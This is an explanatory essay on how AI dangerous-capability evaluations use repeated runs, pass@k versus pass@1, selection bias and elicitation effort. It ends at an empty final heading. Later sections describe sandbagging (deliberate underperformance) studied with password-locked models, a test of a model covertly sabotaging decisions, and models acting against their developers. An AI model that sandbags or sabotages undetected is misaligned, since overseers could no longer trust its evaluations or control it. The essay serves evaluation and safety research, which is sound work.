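# Best-of-n reruns in AI capability evaluation: when the highest score counts and when it is selection bias

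## What the highest score of several runs can mean

AI developers and government institutes test AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They usually try each task several times, vary the instructions and the software around the model, and often report the highest score. This is called best-of-n testing, where n is the number of tries. Some evaluators treat the highest score as the model's true capability, because a determined user can also keep trying, while others treat it as the luckiest of many noisy results. The disagreement matters because developers use these scores to argue that a model is too weak to need stronger safeguards.

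Suppose an evaluator gives a model the same hacking task ten times. The model must get into a simulated company network and copy one protected file. Each complete try is a run, or attempt. The model fails in nine runs and copies the file in one.

One success in ten runs can be interpreted in three ways. It can mean that the model is 10% reliable, so anyone who set it to this task once would probably come away with nothing. It can also mean that the capability exists, because the model did copy the file, and a criminal who can easily restart the program needs only one success. Or the success may have been luck. A model with a true success rate of 3% will succeed exactly once in about 23% of such ten-run tests, and a model with a true rate of 30% will do so in about 12% of them. Ten runs are therefore too few to tell these two models apart, even though one is ten times as reliable as the other.

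The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model, made by Anthropic, finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Both figures are correct, but they give quite different impressions of the model. AISI based its main conclusion on the complete runs, saying the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. It did not extend this conclusion to well-defended systems because the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

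### Why the same model gives different results

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes how likely every possible next token is, and a program picks one at random, with more likely tokens picked more often. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the program always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs should be identical.

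In practice, repeated runs differ. Hardware adds up long sums in an order that depends on how many other requests it is handling, and the order changes the rounding errors. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks. Tools and test environments also add variation, for instance when a command runs slowly or a server times out. An AI agent, meaning a model that acts in a loop, reads back everything it has written and every tool result before each step, so one changed word early on can lead to a different plan.

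Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect on 500 software-repair tasks. They combined three models with two agent programs and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Even at temperature 0, one model's scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. If a researcher changes something, reruns the test once and sees the score rise from 31% to 33%, the increase may just be luck. Each of these scores is an average over 500 tasks, which cancels much of the luck, whereas the result of each run on a single hacking task is not averaged over other tasks.

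The same randomness can help someone who can retry. One of the combinations solved 34.4% of the tasks on average in a single attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% of them at least once, but only 15.5% every time. Researchers call the chance that a single attempt succeeds pass@1, and the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds pass@k.

Evaluators also deliberately rewrite the prompt, which is the instruction the model receives. They improve the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. They raise the budget, usually a limit on how many tokens the model may read and write. A configuration is one fixed combination of model version, prompt, scaffold and budget. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can.

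Elicitation can affect a model's score far more than chance does. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a published security test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a common kind of memory error). Another team, Project Naptime, then gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. Most of the gain came from the scaffold rather than from repeated attempts. The elicitation gap is the difference between what an evaluator obtained from a model and what others could obtain from it, and for the first evaluators it was very large.

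A larger token budget can also raise a model's score. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Around 8% of the institute's shorter hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is a lower bound on what the model can do.

Whether evaluators use the budget for one long run or several short ones also matters. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) found that splitting the budget across parallel attempts helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks where the model works in a lasting environment, such as a codebase. Ten short runs at a network attack are therefore a poor substitute for one long run. A single run can also contain many attempts. In the same experiments,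 the researchers let a model submit up to 999 answers within one run, and in one condition told it after each answer whether it was right.

Kaur (2026) concludes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured rate always depends on both the model and four other things: the elicitation, the scoring rule, the kind of threat the evaluators had in mind and how they sampled runs. Changing any of the other four changes the number without changing the model. So "10%" in the hacking case means 10% with this prompt, scaffold and budget.

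### How a score becomes a decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do a particular kind of serious harm, either when acting on its own or when used by someone who wants to cause that harm. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats the goal as estimating how dangerous a system is, and describes a set of tests by how often it detects each level of danger. Under this description, a set of tests can be good at detecting mild dangers and poor at detecting severe ones.

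A threshold is a level of capability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. It provides the yes-or-no decision that a policy needs. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could create new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during its development. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra was capable enough to need extra protection both during development and at release. According to CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*, OpenAI's internal tests had shown that Astra was well ahead of the company's best public model at the time.

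Whether the evaluator reports an average or a maximum can decide the outcome for a model near the threshold, but it hardly matters for one far above or below. Suppose the threshold in the hacking case is "can complete the attack without human help". With one success in ten attempts, the model meets it. If the threshold is "completes the attack in most attempts", the same model falls well short. Many real thresholds are vaguer than either, so the evaluator has to choose which number counts.

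### Three operations that share a name

An evaluator who writes "We took the best result" may have rerun one configuration, compared several configurations, or compared several versions of the model.

An attacker who can run the same configuration ten times has a definite chance of succeeding at least once. That chance is a real property of the model in use, just as its success rate on a single attempt is, and another evaluator could measure it with fresh runs. It matters to the attacker only if there is a way to pick out a successful attempt, which evaluators call a selector. In the hacking case, the copied file shows which attempt worked. Someone who asks for ten plans to make a toxin has no such signal and may be unable to tell which plan, if any, would work.

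When an evaluator tries several configurations and reports the best one, the choice is based on noisy scores. If twenty prompts each have a true success rate of 10% and each is run ten times, the top-scoring prompt will show three or more successes in about three out of four such experiments. If the evaluator then reports "30% with our best prompt", the excess over 10% is luck, and fresh runs with that prompt would bring the figure back towards 10%. This upward error is selection bias. Real prompts and scaffolds differ in quality, as the Naptime result shows, so a winning score usually mixes a true improvement with some luck, and nobody can tell the proportions from that score alone.

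**Several model versions.** Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and evaluators may test more than one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tests of a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier one. AISI takes this as evidence that later iterations of one model can change estimates of what AI can do. The two counts are weak evidence by themselves, since two equally able versions would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. AISI's reading is more convincing because the newer checkpoint also completed, in 3 of 10 attempts, a second simulated attack that no model had solved before. Small differences deserve less attention. For example, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gave 2 successes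 in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, while AISI's later post gives 3.

When a model has several versions, it can also be unclear which one a score describes. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, received an early version of an Anthropic model that was stronger at AI research than the released version. A high score for that early version would be true of a real system, but not of the one the public can use.

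### Two views of the maximum

People who take the highest score as a model's capability want to avoid calling a dangerous model safe. An attacker doesn't care about the average run. If a model has broken into a network once, it can break into that network, even if it usually fails. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a success conclusively establishes that the capability is there, while a failure is weak evidence that it is absent, because more training, a better scaffold or a new way of using the model might still bring it out. Evaluators have limited time and money, and once a model is public, far more people can look for its capabilities with no deadline. On this view, even the highest score an evaluator finds is probably too low, and correcting it downwards for statistical reasons makes it less accurate.

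Those who distrust the highest score point out that it tends to rise as evaluators add prompts, versions and runs, even if no configuration is better than the others. The result then depends partly on how long the evaluator kept searching, and a thoroughly tested model looks more dangerous than a lightly tested one of equal ability. An attacker who copies the winning prompt gets new random draws at that prompt's true success rate, not the evaluator's lucky result, and often has no answer key to show which attempt worked. If enough searching can push almost any model past the threshold, the threshold no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones. This side worries about calling a safe model dangerous, because false alarms have drawbacks. Anthropic, for example, acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that its cautious cyber safeguards will continue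 to block some harmless requests.

According to Kaur's analysis, a success does not always outweigh a failure. If the question is whether a model can produce a harmful output at all, one reproduced example is strong evidence that it can, and a long list of failed attempts is almost no evidence against it. If the question is how often the model does so, and the suspected rate is fairly high, several hundred trials without a harmful output can be strong evidence of safety. The same record is weak evidence of safety when the harm is very rare.

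### Safety arguments and developers' statements

One configuration that reaches the threshold is enough to show that a model can reach it, but a claim that the model falls below the threshold must hold for every configuration in some stated set.

The more demanding use is as a premise in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. The reasoning is that a model that did not show the capability in testing cannot cause harm by that route. This treats the test result as an upper bound on what anyone will get out of the model. Barnett and Thiergart reject this inference because no principled method exists for checking whether evaluators have drawn out everything a model can do. They allow a partial exception for human misuse, where evaluators might outdo attackers if only the evaluators can retrain the model or work with a version that has had no safety training. That advantage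 disappears if someone steals the model's weights, the numerical values that make it up. The exception doesn't extend to a model acting against its developers' intentions, which might use abilities that no evaluator had found.

A developer's statement about its own model usually claims less. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon (CB-1). It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same verdict. The newer model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying. Anthropic made both judgements from a body of evidence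 in order to choose safeguards. It did not claim that no prompt or scaffold could ever bring either model to CB-2, so a safety case that makes that claim would need further evidence.

Such statements can also rest on a maximum. For the later Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams of experts use the model on demanding biological and chemical tasks and asked graders to score the teams' reports. Mowshowitz quotes the company as saying that no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A low maximum is more reassuring than a low average, provided the teams tried hard and in enough different ways. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have reached that threshold.

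## Deciding which quantity the claim needs

Evaluators need to choose which number they will report before they start testing, because the same runs yield several numbers that can lead to opposite verdicts. If a model copies the protected file in 10% of its attempts at the hacking task, its pass@1 is 10%. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds (pass@10) is about 65%, and the chance that all ten succeed is one in ten billion. For tasks with graded scores instead of a pass or a fail, such as making a program run as fast as possible, the counterpart of pass@k is best-of-k, the expected highest score among k attempts.

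The average pass@1 over many tasks doesn't determine the average pass@k. One combination in the software-repair tests by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have solved about 88% of them at least once in five attempts. It actually solved 52.9%, because it solved some tasks every time and failed others every time. An evaluator who needs pass@k therefore has to run each task repeatedly.

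The right quantity depends on who would do the harm and how. The evaluator has to know how many attempts that person can make, whether they can recognise a good one, what happens to them if one fails, and whether someone could train the model to succeed more often.

### How many attempts the user has

The k in pass@k should be the number of attempts the attacker could make, which may differ from the number the evaluator ran. A thief with one stolen password may get only one attempt before the company notices. Someone looking for security flaws in a program on their own computer can keep starting new runs until they run out of money. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* allowed about $1,000 of computation per attempt at its autonomy tests, roughly the cost of having a human expert work on the task for eight hours. Ten full attempts would cost $10,000, which a criminal group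 could easily afford but a teenager probably could not.

Developers have chosen very different values of k. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists one developer that reported pass@30 on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Another reported pass@12 on such challenges, and often pass@1 on tests of self-improvement. Readers can't compare the two developers' hacking scores directly, because a model is more likely to succeed at least once in 30 attempts than in 12.

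The same problem can arise within one company's results. On a later set of hacking challenges, Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge and its other models 10 to 30. It counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the older models, but some of its lead may come from the extra attempts.

AISI's results for the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones show how much the choice of quantity can change how large an improvement looks. The earlier version completed 3 runs out of 10 and the later version 6. If those counts reflect the true success rates, the chance of success doubled from 30% to 60% for an attacker with one attempt. For an attacker with five attempts, it rose only from 83% to 99%. For an attacker who must break into five such networks in a row, it rose about thirtyfold, from 0.2% to 8%.

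All these figures also depend on how many tokens each run may use. No model in AISI's tests completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who had stopped every run at 10 million would have reported zero in each case. A score from five attempts means little unless the evaluator also states the token budget for each attempt.

As of September 2026, AI had solved 2 problems in FrontierMath Erdős, a set of mathematics problems, under the fixed budget and 5 across all attempts. The fixed-budget count is better for comparing models because it holds resources equal, while the count across all attempts is more relevant to whether AI can solve such problems at all. Comparing one model's total across all attempts with another's fixed-budget score would be misleading.

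### Whether the user can recognise a success

Pass@k counts a success even if nobody could find it among the failures. What a user gets also depends on the selector. Suppose again that a model has a 10% success rate and the user makes ten attempts. With a perfect selector, the user gets a working result 65% of the time. A user who picks one of the ten at random gets one 10% of the time. If the selector finds a working attempt half the time when one exists, the user gets a working result about 33% of the time.

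In many hacking tasks, an attacker can identify a successful attempt effortlessly and almost without error. But picking out the one toxin plan that would work takes expertise, and a person with that expertise needs the model less. If the threat is a novice, pass@10 on such plans overstates the danger unless the evaluator has shown that novices can pick out the working plan.

People can also choose between answers without knowing which is correct. In majority voting, the user asks the same question many times and keeps the most common answer. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that xAI's Grok 3 scored 77.3% on a 2025 mathematics contest with single attempts, and 93.3% when the most common of 64 answers to each question was used. On a set of difficult science questions, voting raised the score much less, from 80.2% to 84.6%.

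Voting picks the correct answer only when that answer is more common than any one wrong answer. A correct answer that appears once in ten attempts will usually lose the vote, but pass@10 would count it as a success. If the user can only choose an answer by voting, the evaluator should test the model with voting and report that score.

A single score can also come from many attempts. Google's scaffold for a software-repair benchmark made several attempts at each task and used the model's own judgement to choose between them. It submitted one answer per task, so its success rate is still a pass@1, but for the model and selector together. The selector is part of the scaffold, so anyone who copies the scaffold gets the same benefit.

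### The maximum and the mean in Google's RE-Bench test

Google's test of whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could do AI research used both a maximum and a mean. The tasks came from RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning tasks that would each take a human practitioner several hours. One task is to speed up a training script without changing the model it produces. Google ran five of the tasks and left out two that needed internet access. On each task, a score of 0 corresponds to the poor solution the model is given at the start, and 1 to a reference solution by the task's author.

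Google divided the agent's 32-hour budget in two ways, into 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of 2 hours. It made 64 short runs and 24 long ones, then repeatedly drew random samples of 43 short runs or 16 long runs and took the highest score in each sample. This estimates the best score that 32 hours of runs would typically produce, and it is more stable than making 43 runs once and reporting the highest score.

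On one task, the Scaling Law Experiment, the agent could not see its score, so it could not tell which of its runs was best. Google therefore used the mean for that task. Taking the maximum was reasonable where the agent could see its score, because a researcher with the same 32 hours would also keep the best version.

Gemini's best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human-written solutions, beating the human solution on two tasks. The model still did not reach Google's alert threshold, which is meant to give early warning before a model can fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. Google had set this threshold above human performance because the tasks are short and need little background knowledge, and it expected AI systems to match people on them fairly early. The threshold also applied to the average across all the tasks, so two very good results were not enough.

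Google first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research evaluation, and later about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow several attempts (Stein-Perlman, 2025, *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*). Both numbers are averages over the benchmark, not scores on a single task.

Google's documents support most of this account. Its model card of 16 April 2025 has no RE-Bench result. In the 9 May version, Google gave an average score of 0.73 and said it had recalculated the result "using METR's methodology". The lower score must have appeared between those dates, and PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information* dates one update of the card to 28 April. Google's explanation doesn't mention extra attempts, but the method Google later described takes the maximum over many runs, as Stein-Perlman's account implies.

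The May card still contained text that fitted the old number. It put the model at roughly 10–30% of human expert performance on average, and it cited the model's "poor median performance" as a reason to think it could not greatly speed up AI research. But someone who can make 43 runs and keep the best is not limited to a typical run, so a poor median is weak evidence about what they could do. Google later dropped this argument and instead based the same verdict on the fact that the model had not reached the alert threshold.

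### What a failed attempt costs

The usual calculation of pass@k assumes that an attacker can fail and simply try again. On a defended network, a failed attempt may alert the security team. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failed attempt ends the whole campaign. The chance that an attempt fails but leaves the attacker free to continue is then r = (1 − p)(1 − d), and the chance of success within k attempts is

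p × (1 + r + r² + … + rᵏ⁻¹).

With a 10% chance of success per attempt and up to ten attempts, the attacker succeeds 65% of the time if failures never end the campaign. If each failure has a 20% chance of ending it, this falls to 34%, and if the chance is 50%, to 18%. If every failure ends the campaign, only the first attempt counts and the relevant quantity is pass@1.

The Last Ones can't supply a value for d, because nobody defends the simulated network. It would therefore be a mistake to present the earlier version's pass@5 of 83% as the danger to a well-defended company.

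In biology, a failed attempt often means a spoiled experiment. A user can ask a model for a hundred laboratory procedures in an afternoon but may have the materials and time to try only two, so the relevant k is two. If 10% of the procedures would work and the user picks two at random, the chance that at least one works is 19%. It would be almost 100% if the user could make a hundred attempts.

The chance that all k attempts succeed matters when a single failure is enough to ruin the whole effort. For example, a model that secretly works against its developers must avoid detection every time. Google tested this ability by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a devious goal to reach without raising suspicion. In a challenge called Decision Sabotage, the model succeeded about 45% of the time, similar to human performance. If each attempt were independent, it would succeed five times in a row about 2% of the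 time.

The chance of five successes in a row, here 2%, is always the lowest of the pass-or-fail numbers, so it can make a model look safer than it is. If one undetected act of sabotage would be enough to cause the harm, the relevant figure is 45%. A developer who relies on the 2% should explain why the harm would require all five successes.

### Whether training could raise the success rate

An early Anthropic policy, from September 2023, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. The tasks tested abilities a model would need to copy itself and survive on the internet without human help. One task was to build a worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer) to carry an AI agent onto poorly protected machines. Anthropic considered the threshold reached if the model passed at least half of the tasks. This cautious bar was part of a safety margin. Anthropic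 wanted a warning slightly before the level of real concern because a model in training could pass that level between two evaluations.

Anthropic justified the one-in-ten rule by saying that a model with a 10% success rate "can likely be easily improved to achieve a much higher success rate". This is a claim about what the model could become, so it matters even if the attacker has only one attempt. If someone can first train the model from 10% to 90%, its current pass@1 understates the danger.

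Ten tries are not many for this purpose, since a model with a true success rate of 10% fails all ten about 35% of the time. Anthropic listed five example tasks, and a model had to pass at least three to reach the threshold. A model with a 10% success rate on every task would reach it in about 77% of tests, so the rule would miss a model that Anthropic would consider worrying by its own reasoning almost a quarter of the time. Anthropic also wanted a person to read the transcripts and work out why the model had failed, which could catch some of these cases.

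Stein-Perlman agrees with the reasoning behind the rule and criticises Anthropic and OpenAI for later giving their models only one attempt at AI research tasks. He also argues that people in the real world often get many attempts or can easily choose the best of several outputs. This is a good argument where the user has a way to pick the best output, and AI research often provides one in the form of a visible score. Anthropic's argument applies even if the eventual user has no such way, as long as the people who train the model can tell good attempts from bad ones.

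Research on reinforcement learning offers a way to test Anthropic's premise. In the most relevant kind of reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. *AGPO* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues that compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models solved more of the problems when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training mostly amplifies solutions the model could already find, and that it can lose some of the rarer ones.

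If this is right, reinforcement learning largely turns pass@k into pass@1, which is what Anthropic's rule assumes. The training procedure helps explain why. A common method compares each attempt at a problem with the average result of a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, all the results are equal and the model has nothing to learn from. With groups of eight, a model with a 10% success rate succeeds at least once in 57% of groups, compared with fewer than 1% for a model with a 0.1% success rate. Xu and colleagues also argue that this training works poorly when the success rate is near zero, adds little when it is near 100%, and helps most in between.

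A success rate of 10% is therefore a reasonable warning sign, though "easily improved" may be too strong. Xu and colleagues discuss results mainly from mathematics, where attempts are short and a program can check the answer. Anthropic's tasks would take a human expert hours. At $1,000 per attempt, a thousand training attempts would cost $1 million, although training on shorter, similar tasks might be cheaper. This kind of training would be much harder without a reliable automatic check, for instance on plans for making a toxin.

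Others dispute that training has to narrow what a model can do. According to Xu and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of rewarding correct attempts and penalising wrong ones. Rewards made the model favour solutions it already found often. Penalties steered it away from wrong answers without restricting it to particular alternatives, which improved pass@k for both small and large k. Xu and colleagues built on this with a method that relies mostly on penalties and gives larger rewards for rarer correct solutions. They report better pass@k on five mathematics benchmarks. On this evidence, the narrowing Yue and colleagues found may come from particular training methods rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

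The research doesn't support reversing Anthropic's argument to make a below-threshold claim. A model that never succeeds in many attempts may still become dangerous if someone retrains it, because training may do more than amplify what is already there. The newer methods may raise pass@k itself, and Xu and colleagues note that a model can learn new solutions from a stronger model. A high pass@k can also mislead, since some successes at very large k may be lucky guesses. Even so, a few real successes are better evidence that training could make a model dangerous than many failures are that it couldn't.

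The narrowing also affects which version of the model is worth testing. If reinforcement learning has removed some rare solutions from the released model, the version before that training may have a higher pass@k. Someone who stole the earlier version could start from those rare successes and train it differently. Testing only the released model would not cover that threat.

### Matching the quantity to the threat

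The table gives a starting point for some common threats. In each case, the evaluator still has to justify the value of k and the budget for each attempt.

| Threat | Situation of the user or model | Quantity to report |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in a program on one's own computer | Many cheap attempts; a working break-in is easy to recognise | Pass@k, with k set by the attacker's budget |
| Attacking a defended network | A failure may alert the defenders | Pass@k reduced for the risk of detection; pass@1 if one failure ends the attack |
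| A novice seeking a biological weapon | Many answers, but no reliable way to choose and few laboratory trials | Pass@1, or pass@k with k set by the number of trials |
| Automating AI research | Many attempts, usually with a visible score | Best-of-k within a fixed total budget; the mean where the score is hidden |
| A model hiding repeated sabotage | One detected attempt exposes it | Chance that all k attempts succeed, if the harm needs all of them |
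| Someone who can retrain a stolen model | Can turn occasional successes into frequent ones if a program can check the results | Pass@k now, as a warning of what pass@1 could become |

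## Planning the search for the best performance

An evaluator who makes a claim about a model's best performance has to decide how many attempts to run, because too few will understate it. Suppose a model's scores on a graded task follow a bell curve with an average of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10, so that about two-thirds of runs score between 40 and 60. The best of 5 runs will average about 62 points, and the best of 100 about 75. An evaluator who reports the best of 5 runs would therefore understate what an attacker with 100 attempts could get by about 13 points on average.

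Trying too few configurations has the same effect. Suppose that one in twenty of the scaffolds an engineer might build would let the model complete the hacking task. Someone who tries five at random has a 77% chance of missing every scaffold that works, and would have to try 59 to bring that chance below 5%. Evaluators don't choose scaffolds at random, so a skilled evaluator can find a good one in far fewer tries. Rerunning a scaffold that doesn't work is no substitute for trying others. Before Project Naptime built its better scaffold, for example, averaging more runs would only have measured GPT-4 Turbo's 5% score more precisely.

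Evaluators should also set the extent of the search before they see any results. Otherwise a developer who wants a low score can stop after a week of weak results, or a researcher can keep searching until a striking score turns up. Repeated checks can also cause errors when evaluators are honest. METR, in an example protocol for testing whether models could carry out harmful tasks on their own, lets evaluators add rounds of runs until the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true scores that fit the data) lies below the threshold, but they must correct for checking more than once. If a model's true score is exactly at the threshold, a single check would wrongly clear it about 2.5% of the time, and five checks on a growing set of runs would do so about 7% of the time. A simple correction is to divide the 2.5% equally among the five planned checks, allowing 0.5% at each.

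### METR's procedure

In 2024, METR published guidelines for conducting the search with two sets of tasks. Evaluators use the development set to improve the configuration and the test set only to score it. They aim for a test-set score that reflects what people, including those who steal and retrain the model, could get from it with a plausible amount of further work. Actively working to draw out the model's abilities also makes it harder for a developer to cheat by training the model to fail the test's particular tasks while keeping the underlying ability.

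The evaluator begins with basic elicitation, which means training the model at least enough to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps, and giving it the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason in writing, run commands and see the output, and handle tasks too long to fit into the text it can read at once. If a new model does these things noticeably worse than its predecessor, it needs more elicitation.

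When several versions of the model or scaffold exist, METR wants evaluators to use the one that performs best. Evaluators can run every version and pick the best, or run a few and explain why they expect those to be the strongest, for instance because those versions did best on a relevant benchmark.

The evaluator then runs the tasks in the development set, finds the most important causes of failure, tries to remove them by retraining the model or improving the scaffold, and runs the tasks again. They may stop once they have fixed every failure that has an easy general fix, such as a refusal, and have tried to remove the other major causes. If new causes keep appearing, they may stop after addressing the five largest.

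They run the test set only after this. They can still fix failures that are easy to fix, but they don't start another round of improvement. If the development score is much higher than the test score, they may have fitted the configuration too closely to the development tasks.

Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they have added is large enough. METR only requires them to say that no known approach would predictably produce a large gain within a week. They don't have to rule out that another team could try a hundred strategies in that time and find one that does. METR suggests checking the declaration later by asking another team to beat the score.

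METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not yet carried out a full evaluation in this way. Its *Notes*, a list of rougher research updates, includes later work on scaffolds and metrics up to November 2026 but no revised guidelines. Some of that work is relevant to the final declaration because it measures how much a different scaffold can still improve performance after competent elicitation.

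### How much better elicitation has added

Changing the evaluator can affect a score more than changing the model. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* compares scores on part of RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks that Google also used. Anthropic got 0.21 from its model Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from the next one, Sonnet 3.7. METR had previously got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6, so the gap between evaluators was ten times the gap between models. Anthropic said that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that weaker elicitation was the reason and argues that Anthropic should have explained the difference. Without that explanation, outsiders can't tell how much of the gap came from elicitation.

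The 5% score that Project Naptime improved on came from the buffer overflow tests in Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, also reran the benchmark's Advanced Memory Corruption tests and raised the top score from 0.24 to 0.76. According to Security Boulevard's *Google’s Project Naptime Aims for AI-Based Vulnerability Research* (2024), they gave the model a code browser, a debugger and a way to run Python scripts, checked its results automatically, and let it pursue several independent lines of attack. These tools imitate how a human security researcher works, so a competent attacker would probably think of them too. Even with the higher scores, Glazunov and Brand thought such systems needed substantial progress before they could have a meaningful impact. Stein-Perlman likewise says that the model was not dangerous, but that Meta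 was wrong to rule out danger based on its own tests.

Other attempts at better elicitation have added much less. METR (2024) ran a series of agents on 195 tasks, such as repairing a server or solving a programming puzzle, with a budget of 500,000 tokens per task, by which point scores had levelled off. With a simple scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI had trained further solved 30%. This gain was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. METR then improved the prompts and tools, had the model propose eight actions at every step, and used a second model, trained on human ratings, to choose between them. Together, these changes raised the score from 30% to 38%, which was not a statistically significant increase.

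METR took this as tentative evidence that nobody can easily make a model much more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. It still expected substantial room for improvement. Few of the tasks concerned dangerous abilities, and METR could retrain the model only through a limited OpenAI service. Two publicly available agents did noticeably worse than METR's simple agent when using the same model, so an evaluator can easily get worse performance from a model by accident.

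METR found a similar result with newer models in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). Claude Code and Codex are scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models, but neither clearly beat METR's general-purpose scaffolds. METR compared them by time horizon, which is how long a human takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in only 14.5% with GPT-5. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the time horizon.

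These results probably differ because most of the gain comes from fixing a poor set-up. Project Zero added basic tools, whereas METR compared scaffolds that already worked well. But an average over many tasks can hide a large gain on a few, and a budget that is ample for one kind of task may be far too small for another, such as The Last Ones. METR's results therefore do little to help a developer rule out long network attacks, unless the developer has also looked for gains on such attacks.

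### Testing the search on models with hidden abilities

These comparisons show only that one team got more out of the model than another, not how well the model could do. Researchers can avoid this problem with password-locked models. They train a model to show some ability only when its prompt contains a password, then try to recover the ability without the password. Because they know what the model can do, they can tell whether a technique has recovered all of it.

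*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) reports that training on a small number of good demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability, even when they covered only a narrow part of the subject. When no demonstrations were available but someone could judge the model's answers, reinforcement learning often recovered it too, though less reliably.

Circuit-breaking makes a password lock harder to break. An ordinary lock changes only the model's output when the password is missing, but in a circuit-broken model, researchers also train the internal representations to differ. On multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction, prompting techniques recovered hidden abilities from both kinds of model, and combinations worked better than single techniques. These included showing the model worked examples and prefilling, in which the evaluator writes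 the opening words of the model's answer. On programming tasks, only further training recovered the circuit-broken models' abilities. Activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model while it runs, was less effective than the other methods.

Prefilling needs neither demonstrations nor training, but it recovers only part of a model's hidden ability, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). An evaluator who has only prompted a model therefore has weak grounds for claiming that it can't do a long, open-ended task. Evaluators who can retrain the model should plan to do so.

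METR suggests running an entire evaluation on a password-locked model as a check. If the lock lowers the final score, the search was too weak. Passing the check is less informative than failing it, since *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models whose sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) comes from goals they have developed or reasoning they do during the test.

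A sandbagging model might also hide only a few abilities. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of ten dangerous tasks split at random into five for training and five for testing. If a model sandbags only on secret cooperation with other models, and that task falls in the test set, training on the five training tasks may not remove the sandbagging. Making the two sets more alike would help, but the training might then teach the model a dangerous skill it lacked.

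### What to decide before the first run

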